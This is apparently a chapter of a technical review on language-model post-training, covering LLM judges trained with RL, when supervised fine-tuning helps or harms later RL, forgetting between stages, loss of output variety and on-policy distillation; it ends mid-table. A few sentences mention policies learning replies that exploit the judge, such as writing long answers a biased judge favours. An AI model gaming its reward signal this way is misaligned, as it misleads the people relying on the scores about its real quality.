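The policy in *Writing-Zero* had no supervised stage, which gives the method its name, but the judge did. Jia and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare 1,000 pairs of texts with known human preferences, showing it each pair in both orders. They kept the 500 pairs on which its verdict matched the human one both times, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base for one pass on the resulting 1,000 critiques. They then trained this judge with RL on about 10,000 pairs, rewarding it for giving the human-preferred text the higher score.

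The judge's supervised stage was meant to keep early RL stable and make the judge's principles more specific. It also biased the judge toward whichever text came second, though RL then removed most of that bias. The policy learned without demonstrations only because the judge had learned from some, and a thousand examples were enough to get the judge started.

The finished judge agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary reward model, which had learned from far more data. Yet training against the judge produced a better policy from both starting points. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is apparently a poor guide to how reliable a judge remains once a policy optimizes against it, though the different RL algorithm may also have contributed to the better results.

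Training a judge with RL is closer to RL with verifiable rewards, since a program can compare each verdict with a recorded human choice. Even so, the evidence on supervised fine-tuning before RL is mixed. *RM-R1* (2025) trains judges that write their own rubrics. It reports that weaker models often fail to find good rubrics for chat with RL alone, which can't reinforce rubrics a model never writes. It therefore first trains the judges on examples from stronger models.

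*MENLO* (2025), which trains models to judge how native a text sounds in 47 languages, found little or no benefit from starting RL from the best SFT checkpoint. The SFT demonstrations contained verdicts without reasoning, whereas Qwen3-4B normally reasons before it answers. SFT on these demonstrations lowered that model's preference accuracy by 3.5%, while RL from the original model raised it by 2.9%. Models trained on the demonstrations tended to copy the placeholder "Your analysis and reasoning here" from the prompt instead of writing an analysis, so RL had no reasoning to improve.

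## How much supervised training, and on what, prepares a model for RL?

The SFT checkpoint with the highest score often does not produce the best model after RL. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and logic puzzles with verifiable rewards, where researchers can easily score thousands of answers. These results apply to essays or medical advice only if their causes are also present when a judge gives the scores.

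### Why a high score before RL can mislead

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models to test whether models that perform better after SFT also perform better after RL. They fine-tuned on mathematics solutions from stronger models, ran GRPO with verifiable rewards, and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks. They varied the number of solutions, which solutions they used, and the number of epochs. The experiments took more than a million GPU hours.

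For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Repeating examples was one reason the two scores diverged. With Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, the SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs on the same examples, but the score after RL stopped rising after two. With Qwen3-4B-Base, more SFT raised the score before RL well above the base model's but lowered the score after RL. Still, in most experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave higher scores than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

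SFT scores could also be misleading when choosing which examples to train on. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but the models performed significantly worse after RL. Kang and colleagues explain that short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, but that they contain little of the reasoning that harder problems require.

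Suppose model A always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem half the time. A scores higher on a single try (Pass@1). But A's rollouts for any given problem are all right or all wrong, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce, whereas B could in principle reach 100%. This difference shows up in Pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 tries, which is 60% for A and practically 100% for B.

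Kang and colleagues estimated Pass@64 from 256 answers per problem. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a correct one is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A problem that the model solves once in 256 tries thus contributes 25%. This measure and the loss on held-out demonstrations, which rises when SFT overfits, both predicted the order of the models after RL much better than Pass@1 did. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right.

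| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

These figures exclude Qwen3, whose final scores were similar regardless of the SFT it received. The two models in the table were already fine-tuned chat models, so the experiment tests the effect of an additional supervised stage.

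Repetition should do similar harm when a judge provides the reward, since the heaviest SFT in the medical-dialogue experiment also left GRPO with near-identical rollouts. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) proposes that the harm arises because fully trained SFT models lose plasticity, the capacity to keep learning. The paper restores plasticity by fusing models and resetting neurons. Without it, a network would presumably learn as poorly from a judge as from an answer key. The result on short examples is harder to apply to judged tasks, since good advice may well be short.

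### The same reversal with a partly judged reward

In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal when a judge supplied part of the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B to detect hidden disagreements in conversations that end in apparent agreement. In one example, a manager tells an engineer to learn "Torch", meaning an old code library, but the engineer studies its modern successor. The model reads the conversation and writes multiple-choice questions meant to draw different answers from the participants.

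The researchers planted the disagreements in synthetic conversations, so they know part of the ground truth. Another model plays the participants and answers the questions. A judge decides whether each divergent question is meaningful and whether it matches a planted disagreement. The reward is the F1 score, which is high only if most of the questions succeed and together cover most of the disagreements.

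For the demonstrations, they collected questions from GPT-5.4 and tried SFT with and without the questions that had failed to reveal a valid disagreement:

| Demonstrations | F1 after SFT only | F1 after a warm start and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Failed questions removed | 26.6 | 51.8 |
| All questions kept | 38.1 | 43.8 |

A developer who chose the data by its SFT score would have kept the failed questions and lost 8 points after RL. However, the columns don't describe exactly the same checkpoints, because the SFT-only models trained on all the training conversations while the warm start used 300.

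Liu and colleagues argue that filtering taught the model to ask precise questions and RL then taught it to ask enough of them. Their results support the claim about RL better than the claim about filtering. After SFT alone, filtering raised precision only from 39.0% to 41.7%, but it cut the average number of questions per conversation from 4.0 to 2.2. With so few questions, the model missed many disagreements and had a low F1. RL easily corrected this, raising the average to 4.5 questions. A model may therefore score low after SFT because of a fault that RL can quickly fix.

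### Matching the demonstrations to the policy

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the data fixed and changed the SFT loss. They compared 19 models on logic puzzles before and after identical RL, and the ranking changed considerably. One version of the loss trains only on tokens that the policy already gives at least a set probability. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this version scored highest before RL and lowest after.

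They blame the mismatch between off-policy demonstrations and the policy's own rollouts. Suppose the teacher usually follows step A with steps B and C, but the policy almost never would. SFT on the teacher's solution makes the policy more likely to write A. During RL, it then writes A but continues differently, and the demonstration didn't prepare it for that.

Their method, PEAR, keeps the usual SFT loss but gives each token a weight:

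1. For every token in a demonstration, divide the probability that the policy gives it by the probability that the teacher gave it. Limit the ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35, so that no single token dominates.
2. For each position, multiply the ratios of all the later tokens, with a small discount for distance.
3. Multiply the token's loss by this product, treating the product as a constant when computing the gradient.

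In symbols, before the limits, the weight of token $t$ in a demonstration of $T$ tokens is

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_\beta$ the teacher, $y_{<j}$ the text before token $j$, and $\gamma$ the discount, which they set to 0.999. If 20 tokens remain and the policy finds each of them much less likely than the teacher did, the weight is about 0.2.

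A token's own probability doesn't affect its weight, so PEAR can still teach the policy something new. For example, the policy might never begin a sentence about bleeding when a patient takes warfarin, but would finish such a sentence much as the demonstration does. The opening then keeps a high weight, so SFT teaches it. When Zhang and colleagues instead weighted each token by its own ratio, the results after RL were worse than with ordinary SFT at three of four model sizes.

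After identical GRPO, PEAR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4 to 6 points over ordinary SFT for three models. For a fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning, PEAR raised it from 14% to 39%. Much of this larger gain may come from avoiding damage that ordinary SFT did to the model. A Qwen mathematics model of the same size, without DeepSeek's training, reached 28% after ordinary SFT and GRPO, so ordinary SFT had probably spoiled abilities that the DeepSeek version already had.

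RL also changed the parameters less after PEAR than after other kinds of SFT, which fits the explanation. A KL penalty during SFT kept the policy closer to the original model, but a strong penalty made the SFT updates less consistent with GRPO's. Staying close to the original model is therefore not enough to prepare a policy for RL.

It is still unclear which form of weighting works best. On one puzzle test, accuracy was 68.75% when each block of eight tokens shared a weight and 45% when each token had its own. The scores are all multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests the test had only about 80 puzzles.

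PEAR's results can be reconciled with Kang and colleagues' finding that solutions close to the model's own made poor preparation for RL. PEAR keeps the long, difficult demonstrations but gives less weight to steps whose continuations the model is unlikely to produce. Both results make sense if a demonstration should contain something the model lacks, at a point the model can reach and continue from.

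The mismatch doesn't depend on the reward, so it should also arise before RL with a judge. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this and leave learned reward models to future work. They did test instruction following on IFEval, which programs can check. After RL, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% with PEAR and 37.3% with ordinary SFT.

PEAR is also harder to apply to demonstrations written by people, because nobody knows the probability that a doctor, for example, gave to each word. It worked about as well when probabilities from Qwen3-32B replaced those from the actual teacher, Qwen3-8B. But those models belong to the same family, and a language model may be a much worse substitute for a doctor.

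### Reasoning or final solutions

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, ask what a model needs before RL if the reward is poor. They used GRPO in mathematics, science and graph puzzles under three kinds of weak supervision:

- Scarce data, with as few as eight training problems.
- Noisy rewards, where a share of the answer key contains the model's own most frequent wrong answer.
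- Proxy rewards without an answer key, such as rewarding whichever answer most rollouts agree on.

The outcome depended on how soon the training reward saturated, meaning that its average first came within 1% of its maximum for the run. With eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7. Few models improved much after saturation. The relation isn't exact, since the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated sooner than the Math version, after 170 steps, but gained 32.1 points. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between model families, because the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned and perhaps had less to gain from learning the answer format.

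Rapid saturation of the training reward was often a sign of memorization rather than efficient learning. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever share of the answer key was wrong. Llama also gave more varied answers than Qwen, so a lack of variety can't explain its poor results. It did lack reasoning faithfulness, which a language model judged by whether the written steps were consistent with the final answer and contained the information needed to justify it. Many of Llama's correct answers came after steps that didn't support them.

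Rahman and colleagues found that variety predicted success only when they excluded unfaithful answers. This complicates the use of Pass@64, which counts only final answers.

To test whether better preparation could help, the study fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Base on the same 43,500 mathematics prompts, one with full reasoning and the other with final solutions only. It then repeated this with a copy of the base model that had been further pretrained on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. In the noisy setting, 70% of problems had wrong answers.

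| Starting point | RL after SFT on final solutions | RL after SFT on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No real gain in any setting | Modest gains with scarce data and majority voting, none with noisy rewards |
| With further pretraining | Modest gains, with noisy rewards only | The largest gains in all three settings |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that SFT on explicit reasoning is necessary for substantial learning under weak supervision. It also made the reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation. But the result comes from one small model family in one subject, and the reasoning examples contained almost four times as many tokens as the final solutions. They note that this difference is negligible beside 52 billion tokens of pretraining, but the plain base model did not receive that pretraining.

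Earlier experiments on two judged tasks, medical answers and ratings of native-sounding text, offer some support. Both found that SFT on answers without reasoning harmed models that normally reason. The cause may be slightly different, since those models lost the habit of reasoning, whereas the Llama base model needed to acquire it. In either case, if a policy works out why a patient on warfarin is in danger, RL can improve that reasoning as well as the wording of the conclusion.

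The tolerance for noise is less likely to carry over to tasks without verifiable answers. Qwen tolerated answer keys with up to 70% wrong entries in mathematics and science, but each wrong entry affects only one problem. A judge that favors long answers makes the same mistake on every prompt, so the policy can learn to write long answers.

It may also matter whether SFT teaches separate skills or whole reasoning traces. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on synthetic tasks in which SFT on separate basic skills let the later RL stage generalize to unfamiliar problems, while SFT on whole traces didn't. However, Rahman and colleagues saw gains on science problems after SFT on whole mathematics traces. Perhaps real solutions contain enough reusable steps to teach the separate skills, but neither set of experiments tested this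 directly.

### Where a warm start helped and where it hurt

Several studies compare RL alone with SFT followed by RL. They use different scoring scales, so scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Starting model | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0 | 53.3 |
| Hidden disagreements | Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 51.8 |
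| Swahili mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| Swahili mathematics | Qwen3-14B | 53.6 | 65.6 |
| Swahili mathematics | Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Video questions (MVBench) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.2 | 64.3 |

The puzzle results come from Zhang and colleagues, with ordinary SFT. Only the task of finding hidden disagreements used a judge in its reward.

In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve school mathematics problems with the reasoning written in Swahili. Their warm start used about 2,300 machine-translated problems. The RL reward combined whether the answer was correct with how similar the reasoning was to a Swahili reference. A reply earned no reward unless it had the right tags, included an equation and met a minimum length.

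The warm start added 12.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, 6.4 for the 8-billion one and 2.0 for the 32-billion one. Lundin and colleagues suggest that the largest model could learn the format during RL, while the smaller ones needed SFT to learn it, though they didn't test this. This explanation is doubtful for the 14-billion model, because it answered 52.8% of the problems correctly before any of this training and so must already have produced a readable answer at least that often. RL alone added only 0.8 points to its score, less than for either of the other models. Each result comes from a single run and a test of 250 problems, so the 14-billion model's RL-only run may simply have gone badly.

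In one study of video reasoning, supervised fine-tuning before RL gave worse results than RL alone. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAuto-R1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads text and video, on an existing set of reasoning examples. The model's score on MVBench, a test of video understanding, fell from 67.1 to 64.0, and RL with verifiable rewards then raised it only to 64.3. With RL alone, the original model reached 71.2. RL alone also scored higher than the combination on the other two benchmarks they tested. They attribute the harm to poor reasoning in the demonstrations, and add that modern models need little help with formats.

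*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) trained models to predict their own behavior, for example whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. The reward was verifiable because running the model on both prompts showed whether the prediction was correct. RL on one type of question often improved answers to other types. SFT on the same data made performance collapse on question types outside the training set, and subsequent RL didn't repair the loss. This comparison covers only question types absent from the training set, so SFT may still have helped on the types it included.

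### What separates these cases

A model needs SFT before RL if it can't produce answers that can be scored. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reports that every RL run without SFT failed on a Llama 3.2 base model in a card game, because the model followed instructions too poorly for the scoring program to extract its answers. This is less of a problem with a judge, which can read a reply in almost any format.

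More often, the model can produce the format but lacks the content. Kang and colleagues found that SFT brought Qwen3 base models no lasting benefit in mathematics, where they were already strong. On logic puzzles, where RL alone achieved little, SFT more than tripled the 8-billion-parameter model's final score. The hidden-disagreement task also required something unfamiliar, and RL without a warm start raised the original score by only 3.3 points. On a judged task, a developer can look for missing content by checking which rubric criteria almost no rollout meets.

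The effect of model size is less consistent. In Swahili, the largest model gained least from SFT. On the logic puzzles, SFT added 38.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 5.6 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A larger model is more likely to have the required skill already, but if it lacks the skill, it may learn more from the demonstrations.

The quality of the demonstrations can reverse the result. Removing failed questions improved the detector of hidden disagreements after RL, while the video model never recovered from training on examples with poor reasoning. The same failures can occur on tasks without answer keys, and may be harder to avoid there because the developer must rely on a judge's opinion to filter the demonstrations.

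Even good demonstrations can do harm if training continues until the policy writes only one kind of answer. The warm starts that helped on judged or partly judged tasks were small: 300 conversations here, and about 2,000 medical consultations and 5% of the available research demonstrations in the earlier studies. None of these studies shows that the amount it used is optimal, and the medical result also depended on the learning rate, so a developer has to compare several checkpoints.

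### Choosing a checkpoint with only a judge

Kang and colleagues recommend discarding any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by Pass@64. Both steps have problems on judged tasks. In the earlier medical study, the SFT checkpoint selected for its lowest held-out loss scored almost zero, although nobody ran RL from it. Pass@64 requires knowing which answers are correct. The nearest substitute is the judge's highest score among many samples, but a similar measure only moderately predicted RL gains in Reflection's experiments with Beam.

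A more useful check is to sample groups of replies from each checkpoint and measure how much the judge's scores vary within a group. Scoring the same replies twice would show how much of that variation comes from the judge's inconsistency. Someone should also read the highest-scoring replies, because variation helps only if the judge is rewarding real improvements. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest in a short trial run of RL may not finish highest. They suggest completing RL from a few checkpoints to calibrate predictions for the others.

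## What does a later stage do to the gains of an earlier one?

Each training stage starts from the previous stage's parameters and can overwrite them. A later RL stage usually does limited damage to what SFT taught, but SFT on text the policy didn't generate can undo much of what an earlier RL stage taught. The damage tends to shrink as the training answers more closely resemble the policy's own outputs. Most of the controlled evidence comes from tasks with verifiable rewards.

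### Two theorems about lost gains

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove that the second stage harms the first in either order. Their theorem on RL after SFT assumes that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution, that the reward has a bound, that the SFT policy reproduces the distribution of the demonstrations exactly, and that RL finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. The proof has three steps:

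1. The best policy after RL is $\pi_{\text{RL}} = \pi_{\text{SFT}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$.
2. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the demonstrations gives the change in the SFT loss:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

3. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the SFT policy's answers. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so $C$ can't be negative. It is zero only if all the SFT policy's answers to a given prompt have the same reward.

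$C$ is also the forward KL divergence from the SFT policy to the RL policy. The result is not very surprising, because a policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly already has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to the policy must raise that loss.

The theorem on SFT after RL assumes that RL has reached a local maximum of the average reward and that SFT then moves the policy by a KL divergence of at least $a$. The proof also relies on a growth condition, under which moving the policy by a divergence $D$ near the maximum lowers the reward by at least $\lambda D$. The reward therefore falls by at least $a\lambda$.

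The growth condition already implies most of the conclusion, and it fails when a task has several equally good answers. If two replies share the top score, SFT can shift probability from one to the other without lowering the reward. An RL run that stops early or has a KL penalty also hasn't reached the maximum reward, so SFT on high-scoring answers could still raise it. Without the growth condition, Niu and colleagues prove only that a small SFT update can't raise the reward by much.

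One study tested SFT and GRPO in both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, using about 10,700 English sentences labeled as grammatical or not. The reward was verifiable, +1 for the right label and −1 for the wrong one. When GRPO followed SFT, the SFT loss jumped and eventually exceeded the original model's. When two epochs of SFT followed GRPO, the average reward dropped sharply and ended at 0.343, below the original model's 0.385. These rewards correspond to accuracies of about 67% and 69%.

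Oddly, training on correct labels left the model worse at labeling than it was at the start. Perhaps this SFT recipe was a poor one. Niu and colleagues also ran SFT directly on the original model, as the first stage of the other order, but they report only its loss, not its accuracy.

### When a higher SFT loss matters

Suppose SFT has taught a policy to answer the patient on warfarin as doctors do. Half of the doctors' replies are careful and score 1, and half are hurried and score 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, RL raises the share of careful replies from 50% to 88%. The SFT loss rises by 0.43 per reply because the policy now writes fewer hurried replies, which is an improvement.

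The SFT loss would also rise if the policy replaced the doctors' phrasing with wording that served the patient equally well. A higher loss is therefore weak evidence of harm when the demonstrations are a few acceptable answers among many. But the loss would also rise if the policy replaced sensible replies with ones that exploit the judge, so somebody still has to read the replies.

RL is likely to do real harm when the demonstrations taught something that the judge doesn't reward. It changes any habit that is connected with the score, and many habits are. In the medical-dialogue experiment, for example, RL alone lowered communication quality by 8 points.

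### Why a policy's own samples cause less forgetting

Whether the model keeps its abilities on other tasks is a more informative measure than the SFT loss. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions (IFEval), answering knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety test sets. The SFT runs used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the GRPO runs used verifiable rewards.

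Each cell gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the others, in percentage points:

| Trained task | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

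Another test was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares replies with GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training. After SFT on instructions, knowledge and arithmetic, it won 23.5%, 11.6% and 0.0% respectively. After RL on a checkable task, it always won between 41% and 43%, so this training did not harm its open-ended conversation.

GRPO differs from SFT in using a KL penalty, advantage estimates and on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimates, learned less but forgot nearly as little. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the low forgetting to the on-policy data.

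Shenfeld et al. reached the same conclusion by comparing four methods on science questions. Two were on-policy and two were off-policy, and one method in each pair also trained on wrong answers. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting than the off-policy ones, so training on wrong answers didn't explain the difference.

On-policy training reweights answers that the policy already writes. An outside demonstration may be an answer the policy would almost never write, and making it likely presumably takes larger changes to parameters that other tasks also use. Shenfeld et al. prove an idealized version of this claim. They show that with a right-or-wrong reward, and under strong conditions on the set of possible policies, RL converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy.

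One experiment trained a small network to label images of handwritten digits, counting any even digit as correct for an even image and any odd digit as correct for an odd one. SFT taught one arbitrary choice of correct labels, while RL let the network keep the correct labels it already tended to give. RL caused less forgetting on a second task, recognizing clothes. But SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when it used the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, so the choice of demonstrations mattered more than the algorithm.

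A doctor could answer a patient correctly in many ways, and SFT trains the model to copy the style of the chosen reply along with its advice. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple linear classifier that fitting the style of the demonstrations can disrupt earlier predictions, even when every demonstration is correct.

It is less clear that KL divergence measures what causes forgetting. Shenfeld et al. found that divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. Chen et al. found a correlation of only 0.52, which would explain about 27% of the variation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model retained more than an SFT model even though its divergence was larger.

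RL can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that long runs erode earlier abilities even on a fixed set of prompts. GRPO provides a learning signal only on prompts whose rollouts differ in score, and the set of such prompts changes as the policy changes.

Unlike these training runs, Dash and colleagues' experiment on following instructions used a judge. RL raised the mathematics score by 2 points, while SFT lowered it by 4. But RL on human preferences has long caused a loss of other abilities, known as the "alignment tax". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that mixing the pretraining objective into RL, as InstructGPT did, reduces this loss substantially.

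In theory, RL may also cause more forgetting with a judge than with a right-or-wrong reward. Many policies can earn the highest right-or-wrong reward, so RL can settle on one close to the starting policy. A judge with finely graded scores may rate only a few answers highest, and a long enough run would move the policy toward those answers, however far they are from the starting policy.

### SFT after RL

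Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, examined what happens to mathematics skills from RL when SFT follows. They found that SFT changed the parameters far more than RL in every layer, and that much of this change was redundant. Randomly discarding half of the parameter changes cost an RL model 5.6 points but an SFT model only 0.9. They propose alternating the two methods as follows:

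1. Run GRPO and collect the problems on which few rollouts are right.
2. Obtain correct solutions to those problems from a stronger model or from people.
3. Freeze the parameters that RL has changed most, and run SFT on the solutions, counting only the tokens where the policy is uncertain.
4. Unfreeze everything and return to RL.

Yuan and colleagues report better reasoning scores than the previous best method, using 1.5% as many demonstrations and 20.4% as much RL data. Their explanation is less certain, because Shenfeld et al. found that the size of the parameter change predicts forgetting poorly. Perhaps choosing the demonstrations carefully matters more than freezing parameters. On a judged task, prompts could be selected by low average score instead of low success rate, though this would also select prompts on which the judge is wrong.

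Yuan and colleagues consider this forgetting a key practical reason for running SFT first. *What Broke & Why* instead attributes the usual order to RL being expensive and unstable, and argues that RL should be used only for what a model can't learn through SFT.

Several published recipes follow RL with SFT on filtered answers from RL-trained models. Training a model on its own filtered answers should change it less than training it on human text. By a lemma of Shenfeld et al., if a share $p$ of a policy's answers passes a filter, the distribution of passing answers has a KL divergence of $-\log p$ from the policy, the smallest possible for any distribution that always passes. That is 0.69 if half of the answers pass and 0.11 if 90% do. Most answers should pass after successful RL, so fitting the filtered set requires little change. The divergence has no such limit for human text, which may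 contain replies that the policy would practically never write.

Answers sampled from the starting model are on-policy only when SFT begins. The dataset stays fixed while the policy changes, so the data gradually become off-policy. Chen and colleagues ran SFT for two epochs on correct answers from the starting model, and the model forgot severely. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on outside answers. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch prevented most of the forgetting.

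A model trained with SFT on answers that the policy generated during a GRPO run learned slightly less than a model trained with GRPO itself and forgot only slightly more. In the digit experiment, SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs matched RL. The outside answers in these studies came mostly from other models, so the comparison with human text is still an inference. If a judge selects the answers for SFT, training on them would also reinforce any errors that the model had already learned from that judge during RL.

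### The loss of variety

A model's answers can also become less varied, which matters for stories, essays and advice on contested questions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this loss across the published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

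The Think version learned from the reasoning of two teacher models. The Instruct version continued from Think's SFT checkpoint with demonstrations from more sources. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version | SFT | DPO on preferences | RL, verifiable | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
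| RL from the base model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed little variety from Think, perhaps because little was left after SFT. Instruct's SFT stage, which started from the narrowed Think checkpoint, regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. A later SFT stage can therefore restore variety if its demonstrations are broad enough.

In creative writing, variety fell by 63% in both versions, although a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-only models kept almost all of the variety but won only about half of the comparisons. Pairwise judging doesn't penalize a model for telling everyone much the same story. Counting distinct words wouldn't reveal the problem either, because Think's wording became more varied as its stories became more alike.

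Olmo's RL stage used verifiable rewards, so these results don't isolate the effect of preference-based RL. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work which found that preference-based RL makes answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the RL objective itself: maximizing the average reward favors a few answers, and a KL penalty counteracts this without removing the cause.

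This pressure should be stronger with a judge. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all correct answers tie, but a judge seldom gives two stories exactly the same score, and the difference may be arbitrary. If two stories start out equally likely, the formula for the best policy makes one that scores 0.1 higher 2.7 times as probable as the other when $\beta = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times as probable when $\beta = 0.01$.

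### Distillation on the student's own answers

On-policy distillation can restore skills from earlier stages without another round of SFT on fixed answers. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by an American AI company, describes its core idea as having a strong teacher grade each token of the student's own answers. The procedure is as follows:

1. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.
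2. The teacher reads this answer and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position. It doesn't write anything.
3. At each position, compute the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.
4. Update the student to reduce the sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

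Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $y_{<t}$ the answer before position $t$. Suppose that after "You should go to" the student gives "bed" a probability of 0.9 and "hospital" 0.1, while the teacher gives "bed" 0.1 and "hospital" 0.9. That position adds 1.76 to the loss, and positions where the two agree add nothing. By contrast, GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

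In distillation, the teacher can be an earlier checkpoint of the student. Notes by Yiran reproduce a Thinking Machines experiment that trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents. When the documents made up 70% of the training mix, accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but the IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher, brought the IFEval score back up to 83%, and accuracy on company questions rose to 41%. One could alternate these two phases to keep adding knowledge.

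Distillation needs no judge, which makes it attractive for open-ended tasks, but the student also learns any flaws the teacher acquired from training with a judge. Reverse KL also gives no signal about good answers that the student never generates.

Using the same model as teacher and student can also make it worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher copy extra information, such as the solution to a problem, and this made reasoning models worse on long reasoning traces.

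### Four stages and three ways to consolidate them

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of repairing a model after several training stages. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, web search, online customer service and instruction following, in that order. They used RL alone for mathematics and instruction following, and SFT followed by RL for search and customer service. Success on all four tasks can be checked.

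Some skills declined in later stages and only partly recovered. The score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, was 25.8 after the first stage, 6.0 after customer service training and 10.2 at the end. The score on Natural Questions, a search test, fell from 45.2 to 14.6 during customer service training and rose to 33.5 during instruction following.

Wang and colleagues then tried three repairs. The first was multi-teacher distillation, which trained the final model on each subject with the checkpoint from that subject's stage as the teacher. The second, which they call self-distilled fine-tuning, applied SFT to the final model using filtered answers from four specialists. The third was model merging, which averaged the parameters of the four stage checkpoints.

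| Model | AIME 2026 | Multi-hop search | Telecom service | IFEval |
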